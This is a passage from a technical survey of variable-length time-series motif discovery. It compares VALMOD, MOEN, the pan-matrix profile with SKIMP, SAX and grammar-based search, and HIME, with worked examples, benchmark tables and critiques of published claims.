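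VALMOD also uses VALMP to build motif sets. It takes the K best pairs and gives each one a radius of D times its own distance, where the user chooses K and D. In the tests, this step took at most about 13 seconds, while computing VALMP took more than two and a half hours, so trying several values of D adds little time. If two windows match perfectly, their distance and therefore their radius are zero, and the set cannot grow at any D. The radius of an almost perfect pair can likewise be too small to include slightly noisier occurrences of the same pattern.

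### Running time and the contrast with MOEN

The first profile and its lists take O(n² log p) time, where the factor log p is the cost of maintaining the lists. In the best case, each further length takes only O(np), so the whole search takes

O(n² log p + (ℓ_max − ℓ_min) np).

With 500,000 windows and p = 50, searching an additional length requires computing 25 million distances. A full profile requires about 125 billion, or 5,000 times as many.

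In the worst case, VALMOD computes a complete matrix profile at every length, which takes O((ℓ_max − ℓ_min) n² log p) time. This is slightly slower than running STOMP separately at each length. Between these extremes, recomputing C individual windows takes O(nC log n) time, which is faster than computing a new matrix profile when C is below n log p / log n. For the same n and p, that limit is about 149,000 windows, or 30 percent of the total.

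The lists also take memory. Each entry holds a distance, a position, a bound, a dot product and two sums. If each value takes eight bytes, 25 million entries need about 1.2 gigabytes. A trace of 10,000 tokens would need only about 24 megabytes.

Abdullah Mueen introduced an earlier exact method for a range of lengths, MOEN, in 2013. Like VALMOD, it uses distances at shorter lengths to bound those at longer ones, and it returns one motif pair per length. According to Linardi and colleagues, MOEN multiplies its lower bound by a number smaller than 1 at every step, so the bound can only loosen. VALMOD's multiplier is a ratio of standard deviations, which exceeds 1 whenever the added value makes the window less variable. In the ten-token example, the new value 6 equals the mean of the window it joins, and the resulting bound of 1.66 is higher than the original distance of 1.62.

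The shape of the data therefore affects how long VALMOD's bound stays useful. The bound gets tighter when a window that starts with a burst of activity extends into a quiet stretch, and looser when the order is reversed. On a trace that drifts steadily up or down, longer windows contain more variation, so the bound tends to loosen.

### Speed on five recordings

Linardi and colleagues tested VALMOD on five datasets: electrocardiograms (ECG) and muscle activity (EMG) from car drivers, brain activity during sleep (EEG), French electric power readings (GAP), and measurements of celestial objects (ASTRO). By default they used 500,000 points, lengths from 1,024 to 1,124, and p = 50. They ran STOMP and Quick-Motif separately for each length, and gave MOEN the whole range. Each time is the average of five runs, and the main comparisons had a 24-hour limit.

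VALMOD was up to 20 times faster than the best earlier methods, though the exact ratio is unknown for the many searches that the competitors failed to finish. Its running time stayed nearly constant as the starting length rose from 256 to 4,096, except on the EMG data. It also grew slowly as the range widened from 100 to 600 lengths. MOEN never finished a search over 600 lengths within 24 hours. In the tests of series size, Quick-Motif was slightly faster on the ECG data, which consists of regular heartbeats. But on series of two million points, Quick-Motif finished only on the ECG data, and VALMOD was about ten times faster there.

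The following results from Linardi and colleagues use the default settings and show how much of this speed comes from pruning. The percentages are shares of all partial profiles at lengths above 1,024, and the times include computing the first matrix profile.

| Dataset | Valid | Non-valid, left alone | Recomputed | Time to compute VALMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 36% | 64% | 0% | 9,653 s |
| EEG | 21% | 79% | 0% | 9,608 s |
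| GAP | 14% | 86% | 0% | 9,601 s |
| EMG | 3.54% | 96.43% | 0.03% | 10,294 s |
| ASTRO | 0.91% | 98.92% | 0.17% | 9,100 s |

The share of valid profiles is a poor predictor of speed. ASTRO had the fewest valid profiles but the shortest running time. Speed depends on whether the valid profiles include the motif pair and whether that pair's distance is below the bounds of all the other profiles. On three datasets this was true at every length, so VALMOD never recomputed a profile. On EMG, recomputation stopped at length 1,058, when the best motif moved to another part of the recording.

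(The ASTRO result also settles an ambiguity in the pseudocode, which counts all non-valid windows when deciding whether to recompute the whole matrix profile. Nearly 99 percent of ASTRO's profiles were non-valid, far above the 30 percent limit, yet VALMOD recomputed hardly any. The program must have counted only the windows that needed recomputation, as the complexity analysis assumes.)

VALMOD spent most of its running time on the first length. It covered all 101 lengths in 2.5 to 2.9 hours, not much longer than the roughly two hours STOMP took for a single length.

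Storing more matches, by raising p from 5 to 150, made no significant difference to the running time. Near-copies in the lists are one likely reason, and another may follow from the formula. If the standard deviation stays the same and the window grows only slightly, a profile is valid only if 2(1 − ρ) < 1 − q², where ρ is the correlation with the nearest neighbour and q is the correlation with the last match on the list. At ρ = 0.95, q needs to be below 0.949, only slightly less than ρ. At ρ = 0.6, it needs to be below 0.45. At ρ = 0.5 or less, no list can make the profile valid, however long it is. Windows without a close match therefore stay non-valid at any practical p.

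### Where the pruning fails

VALMOD failed most clearly on the EMG recording with lengths from 4,096 to 4,196, where it slowed down sharply. Linardi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loose bound on noisy data. At length 4,196, no EMG window had a valid profile because maxLB was below the smallest listed distance in every window, by at least 1.74. On ECG at the same length, maxLB was on average 7.98 above the smallest listed distance.

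The search failed on EMG, which lacked a match that stood out clearly enough from the rest. A loose bound alone doesn't explain the failure. Averaged over the windows, the bound was 64 percent of the true distance on EMG, 85 percent on ECG and 57 percent on ASTRO, yet the search on ASTRO was fast because a few windows still had valid profiles and these contained the motif pair.

Linardi and colleagues also searched much wider ranges, of 2,000 and 4,000 lengths. With 4,000 lengths, VALMOD reached the time limit on the two noisy datasets, EMG and ASTRO, but finished on the other three. Quick-Motif finished only on ECG, where it took twice as long as VALMOD on the larger ranges.

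All five datasets are physical recordings, and no published study appears to have run VALMOD on activation traces. If these results carry over, pruning should work well when a trace contains one nearly exact repeat and poorly when all its matches are mediocre. The choice of trace could then matter as much as the algorithm, since a noisy projection may behave like EMG and a smoother one from the same layer like ECG.

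### How wide a range can VALMOD cover?

Madrid, Imani and colleagues, in *Matrix Profile XX* (the published version of *Finding and Visualizing Time Series Motifs of All Lengths*), argue that VALMOD works only over narrow ranges. Its pruning works for the first few lengths, they write, but the bounds then weaken until they are ineffective. As evidence they give the length ratio, the longest length searched divided by the shortest, which averaged only 1.24 in VALMOD's five case studies. They conclude that VALMOD mainly offers some tolerance for a length that the user has set about 25 percent too short. Their own search of termite DNA has a ratio of 240. (Eamonn Keogh is an author of both papers, so this isn't simply a dispute between rival groups.)

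The criticism applies to the 2018 experiments. The default range has a ratio of 1.10, and extending it to 600 lengths from the same minimum length raises the ratio only to 1.59.

In the 2020 journal version, Linardi and colleagues searched the first 500,000 points of each dataset at every length from 256 to 4,096, a ratio of 16. VALMOD took two days on average, while STOMP was projected to take 320. VALMOD can therefore search ranges with a ratio well above 1.24. But times may have varied widely between datasets, and the paper gives no separate times for EMG and ASTRO, on which VALMOD had reached the time limit with a range of similar width.

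That projection, at over two hours per length, may also overstate VALMOD's current advantage. *Finding and Visualizing Time Series Motifs of All Lengths* reports that STOMP took about 23 hours for 1,380 lengths, or one minute per length, on a slightly longer series and a desktop computer of similar clock speed. At that rate, all 3,841 lengths would take 64 hours, not much longer than VALMOD's two days. The same paper's figure of 42 days for 9,001 lengths of soybean DNA is nearly seven minutes per length, so the rate is uncertain, but still far below two hours. A faster program for the first profile would speed up VALMOD too, and nobody has published a comparison with both algorithms equally well optimized. Quick-Motif is a closer competitor. It took 38 hours on ECG, though its projected time on the other datasets was more than six days.

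The lower bound itself gives a better idea of VALMOD's range than either set of experiments. Suppose that standard deviations stay constant as windows grow, that the best pair has correlation ρ at the new length, and that the last listed match of the most threatening non-valid window had correlation q when VALMOD computed its full profile. VALMOD can confirm the best pair without further work only if

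(ℓ + k) / ℓ < (1 − q²) / (2(1 − ρ)).

The right-hand side is the largest length ratio that one full profile can cover. For q = 0.8 it takes these values:

| Correlation of the best pair | Length ratio covered by one full profile |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 3.6 |
| 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 0.82 | 1.0 |

The bound therefore does weaken with length, as Madrid and colleagues say, but how quickly this matters depends on the best match. A ratio of about 1.2 is realistic for a pair that barely stands out, but far too pessimistic for a nearly exact repeat. It can also be too optimistic, since VALMOD performed poorly on EMG data for lengths between 4,096 and 4,196, a ratio of only 1.02.

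VALMOD can continue past the limit by recomputing the profiles it needs, and their bounds start afresh from the new length. For a range from 5 to 200 tokens, a ratio of 40, three full profiles are enough if the best pair has a correlation of 0.95 at every length and q stays at 0.8. These profiles start at lengths 5, 18 and 65. At a correlation of 0.85, VALMOD needs 19 full profiles, and at 0.82 or below it needs all 196. These counts are too low for a drifting trace, where growing standard deviations weaken the bounds faster. They can be too high when only a few windows need recomputation.

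A matrix profile does give a lower bound on the profile for the next length, although Madrid and colleagues claim that it gives none. A window's nearest-neighbour distance gives its highest correlation, and putting that correlation into VALMOD's formula gives a lower bound on all the window's distances at the next length.

Another of their objections holds at any length ratio. Beyond the shortest length, VALMOD gives exact distances for only some of the windows, fewer than one in a hundred on the ASTRO data. These distances are enough to find the best pair at each length, but not to map every repeated pattern in a trace or to show that a particular window has no close match at any length.

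## A profile for every length: the pan-matrix profile and SKIMP

The pan-matrix profile includes every entry that VALMOD leaves unresolved. Madrid and colleagues define it as a matrix whose rows are ordinary matrix profiles, one for each window length. The user sets a shortest length L, a longest length U and a step S, and the rows cover L, L + S, L + 2S and so on up to U. A companion matrix, the pan-matrix profile index, records where each window's nearest neighbour starts.

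Madrid and colleagues propose an algorithm for filling in the matrix, SKIMP (Scalable Kinetoscopic Matrix Profile), which the user can stop before the matrix is complete.

### Reading the heatmap

A series of 8,330 points searched at 800 lengths already gives more than six million entries, so Madrid and colleagues draw the matrix as a heatmap. The horizontal axis is the window's start, the vertical axis is its length, and darker cells mean closer matches. They explain the picture with a text string, in which two windows either match or don't:

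d3icdmy19qicdmnu19a

The string "icdm" starts at positions 3 and 11, and "19" starts at positions 8 and 17. The dark cells at each length are:

| Window length | Starts with a match elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 5 | none |
| 4 | 3, 11 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 11, 12 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 8, 11, 12, 13, 17 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 17, 18 |

The first "icdm" forms a dark triangle. At length 1 the triangle covers starts 3 to 6, because each of the four characters recurs. It loses one start with each added character, until only start 3 remains at length 4. This apex gives the motif's position and full length, since the windows at length 5, "icdmy" and "icdmn", differ. The second "icdm" has its apex at start 11, and the two copies of "19" have theirs at length 2. The "d" at position 1 also recurs, but only as a single character, much like the chance matches of very short windows.

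Strings always produce complete triangles, because every part of a repeated string also repeats, but real-valued series may not. Madrid and colleagues embed noisy sine waves in a toy series and find a "detached motif", a dark region that doesn't extend down to the shortest lengths. This happens because noise can outweigh the signal in a short window. Suppose two copies of a sine wave of amplitude 1 each carry independent noise with variance 0.05. Over a full period the wave has variance 0.5, so the copies have a correlation of about 0.5/0.55 = 0.91. Over a quarter period centred on a crest, the wave is nearly flat and its variance is only 0.0077, so the correlation falls to about 0.0077/0.0577 = 0.13. If activation traces are similarly noisy, some of their motifs could be visible only in long windows, but no published study appears to have computed a pan-matrix profile for activations.

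The shading also needs a common scale, since raw distances grow with length. STUMPY divides each distance by 2√ℓ, the largest value it can take. Since d² = 2ℓ(1 − ρ), the scaled distance equals √((1 − ρ)/2) at every length, so 0.2 always corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. STUMPY uses 0.2 as its default cutoff between dark and light, although a contrast adjustment, also on by default, can change which entries fall below it.

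### How SKIMP fills the matrix

Neighbouring rows are usually similar, and SKIMP uses this to decide which rows to compute first. It arranges the lengths in a balanced binary search tree and visits them breadth-first, starting with the middle length, then the middle of each half, then the middle of each quarter, and so on. At each length it runs a standard single-length algorithm such as STOMP and stores the row. SKIMP is an anytime algorithm, so the user can stop it after any row, and every entry is exact if it runs to the end.

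Until then, the heatmap has gaps. STUMPY's version fills each one with a copy of the row for the next longer computed length, so the heatmap looks blocky at first and sharpens as SKIMP computes more rows. Copying downwards suits the triangles, because a pattern that matches over 100 points usually matches over 90 as well. However, a motif much shorter than the shortest computed length stays hidden.

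The termite DNA mentioned earlier has motifs of lengths 68 and 610. Over the range from 1 to 800, the first seven rows SKIMP computes are near lengths 400, 200, 600, 100, 300, 500 and 700, and the eighth is near 50. Several of the early rows use lengths shorter than the long motif, but the eighth is the first to use a length shorter than the short motif. That is why four rows were enough to reveal the long motif in Madrid and colleagues' demonstration, while the short one took eight. A program that worked upwards from length 1 would have covered only lengths 1 to 8 after eight rows.

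Halving the range of lengths spaces the rows evenly, which favours long motifs. Madrid and colleagues searched lengths from 10 to 2,400 in their full termite experiment, where the first row for a length below 66 would be the 32nd computed. Tripling the upper length therefore means the user has to wait for about four times as many rows to find the same short motif.

### How much work a usable picture takes

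STOMP takes O(n²) time per length, so R lengths take O(n²R) time. The finished matrix takes O(nR) space. Madrid and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can compute every entry in less time, but they don't prove it.

Their main test case comes from an industrial distillation column, a large apparatus whose temperature changes slowly. Engineers search a year of readings taken once a minute, or 525,600 points. Most patterns last about a day, but summer rain can cool the column quickly and produce patterns of only a few hours. The search therefore covers 1,380 lengths between one hour and one day. By the estimate of Madrid and colleagues, brute force would take about 48 years, and running STOMP at every length would take 23 hours. (The first figure is about 18,000 times the second. Removing the window length from the running time explains a factor of at most 1,440, so the estimates must also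 assume different speeds per step.)

For the convergence test, Madrid and colleagues replaced the engineers' data with a series spliced from public industrial benchmarks. They measured the root-mean-square error between SKIMP's unfinished matrix and the complete one, then repeated the test on soybean DNA. The longer version of the paper, *Finding and Visualizing Time Series Motifs of All Lengths*, adds an earthquake recording. The row counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

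| Data | Points | Lengths | Work until the error is below 10% | Rows computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column (substitute data) | 525,600 | 1,380 | 3% | about 41 |
| Soybean DNA | 402,540 | 9,001 | 4% | about 360 |
| Earthquakes | 5,200 | 1,991 | 15% | about 299 |

These results are good but weaker than the paper's general claim that SKIMP typically reaches 99 percent accuracy with less than 1 percent of the work. The timing for the distillation column is also inconsistent. Madrid and colleagues say that 3 percent of the work takes 41 minutes and that the full run takes ten hours, but 41 minutes is nearly 7 percent of ten hours. It is 3 percent of the 23 hours they state elsewhere.

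SKIMP can also miss a rare, short motif even when the average error is low, because such a motif occupies very few entries. For the termite DNA, the matrix from length 10 to 2,400 has about 36 million entries. Two copies of a 66-base repeat form two triangles that total about 3,300 entries, or one in 11,000. If the unfinished matrix were wrong by the full width of the scale in all of these entries and perfect everywhere else, the root-mean-square error would be only about 1 percent. An analyst who stopped at 10 percent error could therefore miss the repeat.

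How long a motif stays visible as the windows grow matters more. In tests by Ranade, a true motif remained a best match for a median of eight consecutive lengths. On the distillation data, SKIMP's rows were still about 34 lengths apart when the error fell below 10 percent, so a motif that persisted for only eight lengths could easily fall between two rows. The comparison is rough, since motifs in longer windows should persist over more lengths, and a pair can stay dark in the profile after another pair becomes the best match. A direct test would be to plant motifs of known lengths and count how many SKIMP recovers after each row, but Madrid and colleagues report only the average error.

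### Tests on DNA, earthquakes and crowds

DNA suits this kind of test because biologists have already catalogued many of its repeats. Madrid and colleagues converted the 16,326 bases of the termite's mitochondrial DNA into a numerical series and found strong motifs of about 66 and 610 bases. The published genome has a 66-base repeat unit, A, and a second type, B, with one complete unit of 562 bases and a partial unit of 38.

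Madrid and colleagues add 562 and 38 to get 610 and report near-perfect agreement with the 612 bases they read off the heatmap. The sum is 600, so the heatmap's value is 2 percent too high. They also don't explain why the lengths of a complete unit and a fragment should add up to the length of a single repeated stretch. The A repeat is therefore the clearer success. Their automatic procedure, which takes the lowest entry in the matrix, excludes the entries around it and repeats, gave lengths of 70 and 615 for the two motifs. The motifs remained visible after Madrid and colleagues randomly changed each base with probability 1/64.

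Soybean mitochondrial DNA is a harder case, with 402,540 bases and repeats whose lengths span three orders of magnitude. Madrid and colleagues searched every length from 1,000 to 10,000. The complete matrix would take about 42 days, but its basic shape emerged in half a day, when SKIMP had computed roughly 107 rows. The two repeats they highlight are close to the published ones:

| Repeat | Published start | Start in the heatmap | Published length | Length in the heatmap |
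|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | 33,155 | 33,129 | 4,692 | 4,800 |
| R1d | 255,146 | 255,146 | 6,502 | 6,850 |

Both lengths are too long, by 2 and 5 percent, probably because a window slightly longer than its repeat still correlates well, which blurs the apex of a real-valued triangle. The length read from a heatmap is therefore an estimate that depends on how close a match has to be to count.

In the earthquake test, motif length mattered because seismologists can estimate an earthquake's magnitude from how long its signal lasts. Analysts usually judge the end of the signal by eye. *Finding and Visualizing Time Series Motifs of All Lengths* used four earthquakes near Parkfield, California, two from each of two locations. Earthquakes from the same place produce similar waveforms, so each pair should form a motif about as long as the signal. The top two motifs lasted 43 and 21 seconds. A standard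 formula converts these durations to a magnitude difference of 0.70, compared with 0.75 in the earthquake catalogue. This is a single comparison on a recording from which the researchers had removed the irrelevant stretches, so it doesn't establish the method's general accuracy.

The complete matrix can also be used to find anomalies, which correspond to its high entries. Madrid and colleagues looked for unusual periods of between one and ten days in pedestrian counts from a metro station in Taipei. The top four were two typhoons (27 and 32 points long), a New Year holiday (59 points) and the Chinese New Year (185 points). They report that searching with one-day windows misses both holidays, and searching with one-week windows finds only the Chinese New Year.

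### Choosing the longest length

SKIMP still needs an upper length U. Madrid and colleagues call this a parameter "only in a very weak sense", because any U longer than the longest motif gives a matrix that contains all the motifs. For the termite they set U to 2,400 and estimate that about 75 percent of the computation was wasted on lengths beyond the longest motif.

To avoid this waste, they propose a search by doubling. The program computes a matrix profile at length 8, which they consider the shortest sensible motif length, and finds the highest correlation between any window and its nearest neighbour. If this is at least a threshold t, the program doubles the length and tries again. When the best correlation drops below t, the search stops and the current length becomes U. SKIMP can reuse the rows from this search, so the search adds little work. The rows at lengths 8, 16, 32 and 64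 also cover the short motifs that SKIMP's even spacing reaches late.

With t = 0.988, which Madrid and colleagues say worked for all the DNA they considered, they report an upper length of 660 for the termite. The doubling search itself never tests 660. It passes at 512 and fails at 1,024, so 660 must come from a curve of the best correlation at many lengths. Stopping at 1,024 would still save 58 percent of the rows. (The published pseudocode doubles once more before it returns, which gives 2,048 and saves only 15 percent.)

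The R package tsmp adds a refinement step. According to its *Pan Matrix Profile upper bound* documentation, it doubles the length from 8 until the correlation falls below a threshold t, then searches the last interval in smaller steps. For the termite with t = 0.988, its code would test lengths 640, where the correlation meets the threshold, and 768, where it doesn't.

However, the default threshold in tsmp is 0.95, not 0.988. In the termite data, the best correlation appears to stay above 0.98 up to length 2,400, so the default would not have stopped the search. In a noisier series, the best correlation could fall below 0.988 while real motifs remain. Madrid and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold depends on the domain, and in their pseudocode they tell the user to set it "with domain knowledge". The search can also miss detached motifs, because it stops at the first length where the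 best correlation falls below the threshold, and the correlation of a noisy pattern can rise again in longer windows.

Both versions of the paper nevertheless call the method the first truly parameter-free algorithm for motif discovery. That description is only partly fair, and "free of a fixed length" would be more accurate. Replacing one required length with a generous range is an improvement, because a wrong length can hide a motif, while an upper length that is too high only adds computing time. But the doubling search replaces U with t, and a value of t that is too high can hide long motifs. A user who stops SKIMP early also has to decide when to stop, and U then affects the result because it determines which lengths SKIMP visits first.

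### Can one row help compute the next?

SKIMP computes every row from scratch. Madrid and colleagues justify this with two claims that are wrong if taken literally: that z-normalization makes it impossible to reuse calculations between lengths, and that one row gives no upper or lower bound on the next.

The dot products behind the distances do carry over. Extending two windows by one point adds a single product:

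q(i, j) at length ℓ + 1 = q(i, j) at length ℓ + tᵢ₊ℓ tⱼ₊ℓ.

In the ten-token trace from the first section, the windows at tokens 1 and 4 have a dot product of 31 at length 4. Their next values are 2 and 8, so the dot product at length 5 is 31 + 16 = 47. Running totals give the new means and standard deviations, so the distance can be computed in constant time. This doesn't help much with a full row, because STOMP's diagonal shortcut is just as fast and needs very little memory. Carrying the products from one length to the next would require storing all of them, about 1.1 terabytes for the distillation data.

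VALMOD's formula gives a lower bound on a window's nearest-neighbour distance at a longer length. For an upper bound, the program can extend the window and its current nearest neighbour by one point and compute their new distance. The new nearest neighbour can't be farther away than that, as long as the old one still fits in the series and outside the exclusion zone. For the window at token 6 of the ten-token trace, the bounds at length 5 are 1.66 and 1.90, and the true distance is 1.90.

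Bounds of this kind also existed already. Ranade credits Mueen's 2013 work on MOEN with upper and lower bounds on the change in a pair's distance when both windows grow or shrink by one point. The journal paper on MOEN, by Mueen and Chavoshi (2015), is titled *Enumeration of time series motifs of all lengths*, but Madrid and colleagues don't cite MOEN and write that they know of no other algorithm that finds all motifs of arbitrary lengths.

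Madrid and colleagues' conclusion is better supported than the claims they draw it from. Whether a bound saves work depends on what the search must return. VALMOD's bound saves work because the search needs only the best pair. To complete a row of the pan-matrix profile, VALMOD would have to find the exact nearest neighbour of every window, including windows that resemble no other.

In the tests by Linardi and colleagues, 64 percent of the profiles were non-valid even for the electrocardiogram, the most favourable dataset. That is about twice the share at which recomputing the whole row becomes faster, so VALMOD would usually have had to compute the full row. This is an inference from averages over 100 lengths, and a better bound could change it. Still, it supports using VALMOD to find the best pair at each length and the pan-matrix profile to get all the entries.

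Without z-normalization, extending two windows never reduces the distance between them, so a window's nearest-neighbour distance never falls as the length grows. Its value at a skipped length must therefore lie between the values at the computed lengths on either side. In *APUMPEDI*, Zhang and Nikovski (2022) use this bound to compute only a few evenly spaced rows and interpolate the rest. They also show why this fails under z-normalization, with an artificial series in which one window's nearest-neighbour distance falls when its length increases from 10 to 11.

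Zhang and Nikovski tested several kinds of interpolation on 15 recordings from the Curiosity rover on Mars and 15 random series. Copying the previous row was the least accurate in every test, and they recommend a smooth curve that never decreases. STUMPY's heatmap also relies on copying, but it uses a different distance and copies from the next longer row. Zhang and Nikovski's definition excludes only the window itself from its possible neighbours, so many of the distances in the rover data may be to trivial matches. The drawback of the simpler relation is that raw distances compare levels as well as shapes, so two identical rises at different heights would no longer match.

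### Software

STUMPY offers three versions of SKIMP: stimp for one computer, stimped for a cluster and gpu_stimp for graphics processors. Each call to the update function computes the row for one more length. By default, stimp starts at length 3, goes up to the largest allowed window, and computes only about 1 percent of each row with an approximate algorithm. The default result is approximate because many rows are missing and the others are incomplete. Setting the percentage to 1.0 makes each computed row exact.

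The stimp code stores distances but not the positions of the neighbours, so to see what a dark region matches, the user has to compute an ordinary matrix profile at that length. In R, tsmp's *Pan-Matrix Profile* function stores both. By default it computes profiles at 20 lengths, evenly spaced from 10 to half the length of the series, and it can add more lengths to an existing result.

Memory can become a problem before running time does. For the distillation data, *Finding and Visualizing Time Series Motifs of All Lengths* puts the full matrix and its index at 8.7 gigabytes. It suggests writing finished rows to disk and keeping in memory only a version reduced to screen width, at most 7,680 pixels, for the heatmap.

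Computing a separate matrix profile at each length can be faster than using the specialized function stimp. For 51 lengths on 64,000 points, Ranade measured 134 seconds for stimp, 75 seconds for separate exact STUMPY runs, and 6.4 seconds for separate SCAMP runs on the same machine. SKIMP is only an order in which to compute ordinary matrix profiles, so a user can get the same early overview by running SCAMP at the middle length first, then at the middle of each half, and so on.

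## Giving up exactness to cover more lengths

An exact search guarantees finding the best pair only at the lengths it covers. For example, searching every length from 256 to 512 doesn't show whether the series contains a motif of 2,000 points. Approximate methods miss some matches, but they can cover a wider range of lengths, or the same range on a much longer series.

Gao and Lin (2018), in *Efficient Discovery of Variable-length Time Series Motifs with Large Length Range*, use a dishwasher's power consumption to show why a search should cover a wide range of lengths. A basic wash cycle of about 350 points repeats often, but the recording also contains a motif of 1,534 points and a rare one of 2,791. Their approximate algorithm, HIME, found all three within seconds. On three series of 160,000 points, HIME took less than a minute each, while the exact method MOEN took between 16 hours and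 3.1 days to search lengths from 300 to 2,300.

Approximate methods differ in which comparisons they skip, and so in which motifs they miss.

### Turning windows into words

HIME and several older methods first convert windows into short words, because a program can look up identical words in a table without comparing every pair. The usual conversion is SAX (Symbolic Aggregate approXimation), which z-normalizes a window, divides it into w equal segments, averages each segment and replaces each average with a letter. The boundaries between letters divide the normal distribution into equally likely parts. With three letters, the boundaries are −0.43 and 0.43, so a segment average below −0.43 becomes a, one above 0.43 becomes c, and anything between becomes b.

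Three windows of the ten-token trace from the first section get these words:

| Window start | Values | Word with 2 segments | Word with 4 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 3 | ac | abcb |
| 5 | 2, 2, 4, 8 | ac | aabc |
| 7 | 4, 8, 10, 6 | ac | acca |

The windows at tokens 1 and 7 are the motif pair, with a correlation of 0.95. They share the two-letter word ac, but their four-letter words differ because two values of the second window, 0.447 and −0.447 after normalization, lie just beyond the boundaries. The window at token 5 also gets the word ac, although its correlation with the window at token 1 is only 0.29. A program can later remove the false matches that coarse words produce by computing the true distances, but it cannot recover the real matches that fine words miss.

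### Grammar-based search

Grammar-based methods slide a short window along the series, record the window's word at each position, and drop any word that repeats the one before it. They then search the resulting text for repeated word sequences, usually with the Sequitur algorithm. Sequitur replaces any pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs twice with a new symbol, called a rule, and removes any rule that it uses only once.

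*Ensemble Grammar Induction For Detecting Anomalies in Time Series* (2020) gives the example ab, bc, aa, cc, ca, ab, bc, aa. When Sequitur reaches the second "ab, bc", it creates a rule R1 for that pair. The pair "R1, aa" then occurs twice, so it becomes R2. R1 now appears only inside R2, so Sequitur replaces it there with "ab, bc". This leaves R2, cc, ca, R2, where R2 stands for "ab, bc, aa". Sequitur has found R2, a candidate motif, without being given its length.

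The three words of R2 start at positions 1, 8 and 15 in the first occurrence, a span of 14 positions, and at 29, 34 and 40 in the second, a span of 11. A grammar can therefore match occurrences of unequal length, which a matrix profile can't. This could help with network computations that vary in duration, though that is an inference from how the method works.

Sequitur is also fast, since its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence (*Anomaly detection and motif discovery in symbolic representations of time series*, 2017). GrammarViz, an open-source program for finding patterns in time series, combines Sequitur with SAX and also offers Re-Pair, a slightly slower grammar algorithm.

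Grammar-based search is likely to miss long motifs, especially noisy ones, because a long motif becomes a long sequence of words and every word has to match. If each of 30 words matched independently with a probability of 0.95, the whole sequence would match only 21 percent of the time. Gao and Lin show two similar 500-point stretches from an insect recording that turn into 27 and 33 words, of which only the first two match. In their tests on random walks, the longest motif that Sequitur found stopped growing at 886 points, even when they doubled the series from 8 to 16 million points.

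### Growing motifs from short seeds with HIME

HIME (Hierarchical based Motif Enumeration) gives each candidate stretch a single word, whatever its length, which avoids long word sequences. The user sets a minimum length, which was 300 points in most of the tests, and the number of letters per word, usually six. The program chooses the alphabet size by sampling pairs of windows and finding the size at which the distance estimated from the words is about half the true distance.

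Before the search, HIME links each window to the next noticeably different one, so that it can extend a stretch in large steps. It also links each window to the one that starts one point later, so that it can begin a new search at every position.

HIME searches from left to right. It joins each window to the next different one and computes a six-letter word for the combined stretch. Running totals make this equally fast at any length. HIME then checks a table for an earlier stretch of similar length with the same word. If there is none, it stores the new stretch and moves on.

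If there is a match, HIME extends both stretches, computes new words for them and checks the table again, repeating this until it finds no match. In Gao and Lin's illustration, stretches of length 50 starting at positions 30 and 1,100 share the word ccaa. When extended to length 80, they share the word ccba, so HIME keeps the longer match and deletes the shorter one.

HIME computes true distances only at the end. It discards pairs whose distance is above a threshold that depends on their length L:

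R(L) = 0.02L.

This threshold becomes very loose for long motifs. Substituting it into the identity d² = 2L(1 − ρ) shows that a pair passes if its correlation is at least 1 − 0.0002L:

| Length | R(L) | Lowest correlation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 200 | −1 |

At a length of 5,000 points, HIME's threshold R(L) accepts uncorrelated stretches, and at 10,000 it can't reject anything. Long pairs must still share a six-letter word, so they have roughly the same outline, but the final check no longer confirms that they are close. A threshold proportional to √L would require the same correlation at every length. For short windows, R(L) would be too strict, requiring a correlation of 0.999 at 5 tokens and 0.96 at 200. Anyone using HIME on activation traces would probably need a different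 threshold.

The loose threshold also weakens one of the paper's case studies. In a series of 26 million points made from the human Y chromosome, HIME found motifs of 18,000 and 22,000 points in a region that biologists already knew to be full of near-identical repeats. Gao and Lin point out that the first 2,000 points of each pair are farther apart than the threshold for that length, so a search with 2,000-point windows would have missed them. The known repeats make the finding plausible, but the default threshold accepts any pair at 18,000 points, so the comparison between the two lengths mostly reflects the threshold.

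### How fast HIME is, and what it misses

Gao and Lin timed HIME on random walks, using a laptop. HIME's times include the final distance check, and the two longer STOMP times are estimates.

| Points | Lengths of the motifs found | HIME, all lengths | STOMP, one length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 to 3,020 | 1.6 minutes | 2 hours |
| 4 million | 300 to 5,104 | 11.5 minutes | 5 days |
| 16 million | 300 to 10,795 | 2.5 hours | 68 days |

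The range of lengths in this table is less impressive than it looks. The motifs come from a random walk, which has no built-in repeats, so they are chance resemblances. Any candidate would have passed the threshold applied to the longest of them.

Faster software has since reduced HIME's speed advantage. In timings by Ranade, SCAMP took about 24 seconds per length for a million points on a server with 44 virtual processors. At that rate, all 2,721 lengths from 300 to 3,020 would take about 18 hours, compared with 227 days at the rate in the table. HIME is still several hundred times faster, taking 1.6 minutes on a laptop.

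A test with planted motifs gives better evidence that HIME finds real repeats. Gao and Lin hid four motifs, of 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 points, in a random walk of three million points. Each had ten copies with 5 percent noise. HIME's matches overlapped the planted positions by more than 80 percent for the three shorter motifs, but for the longest they did so in only six of ten trials. Sequitur, even with its best settings, averaged 45 percent at 1,500 points and between 10 and 30 percent at the other lengths.

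In tests with different numbers of copies of the 6,000-point motif, HIME became reliable only above six copies. Each extra copy adds short pieces that might match and start the growth. HIME is therefore likely to miss a long motif that occurs only two or three times, which is the case that a motif pair search handles best. It can also miss a noisy motif that is recognizable only in long windows, because the growth has to start from a match near the minimum length.

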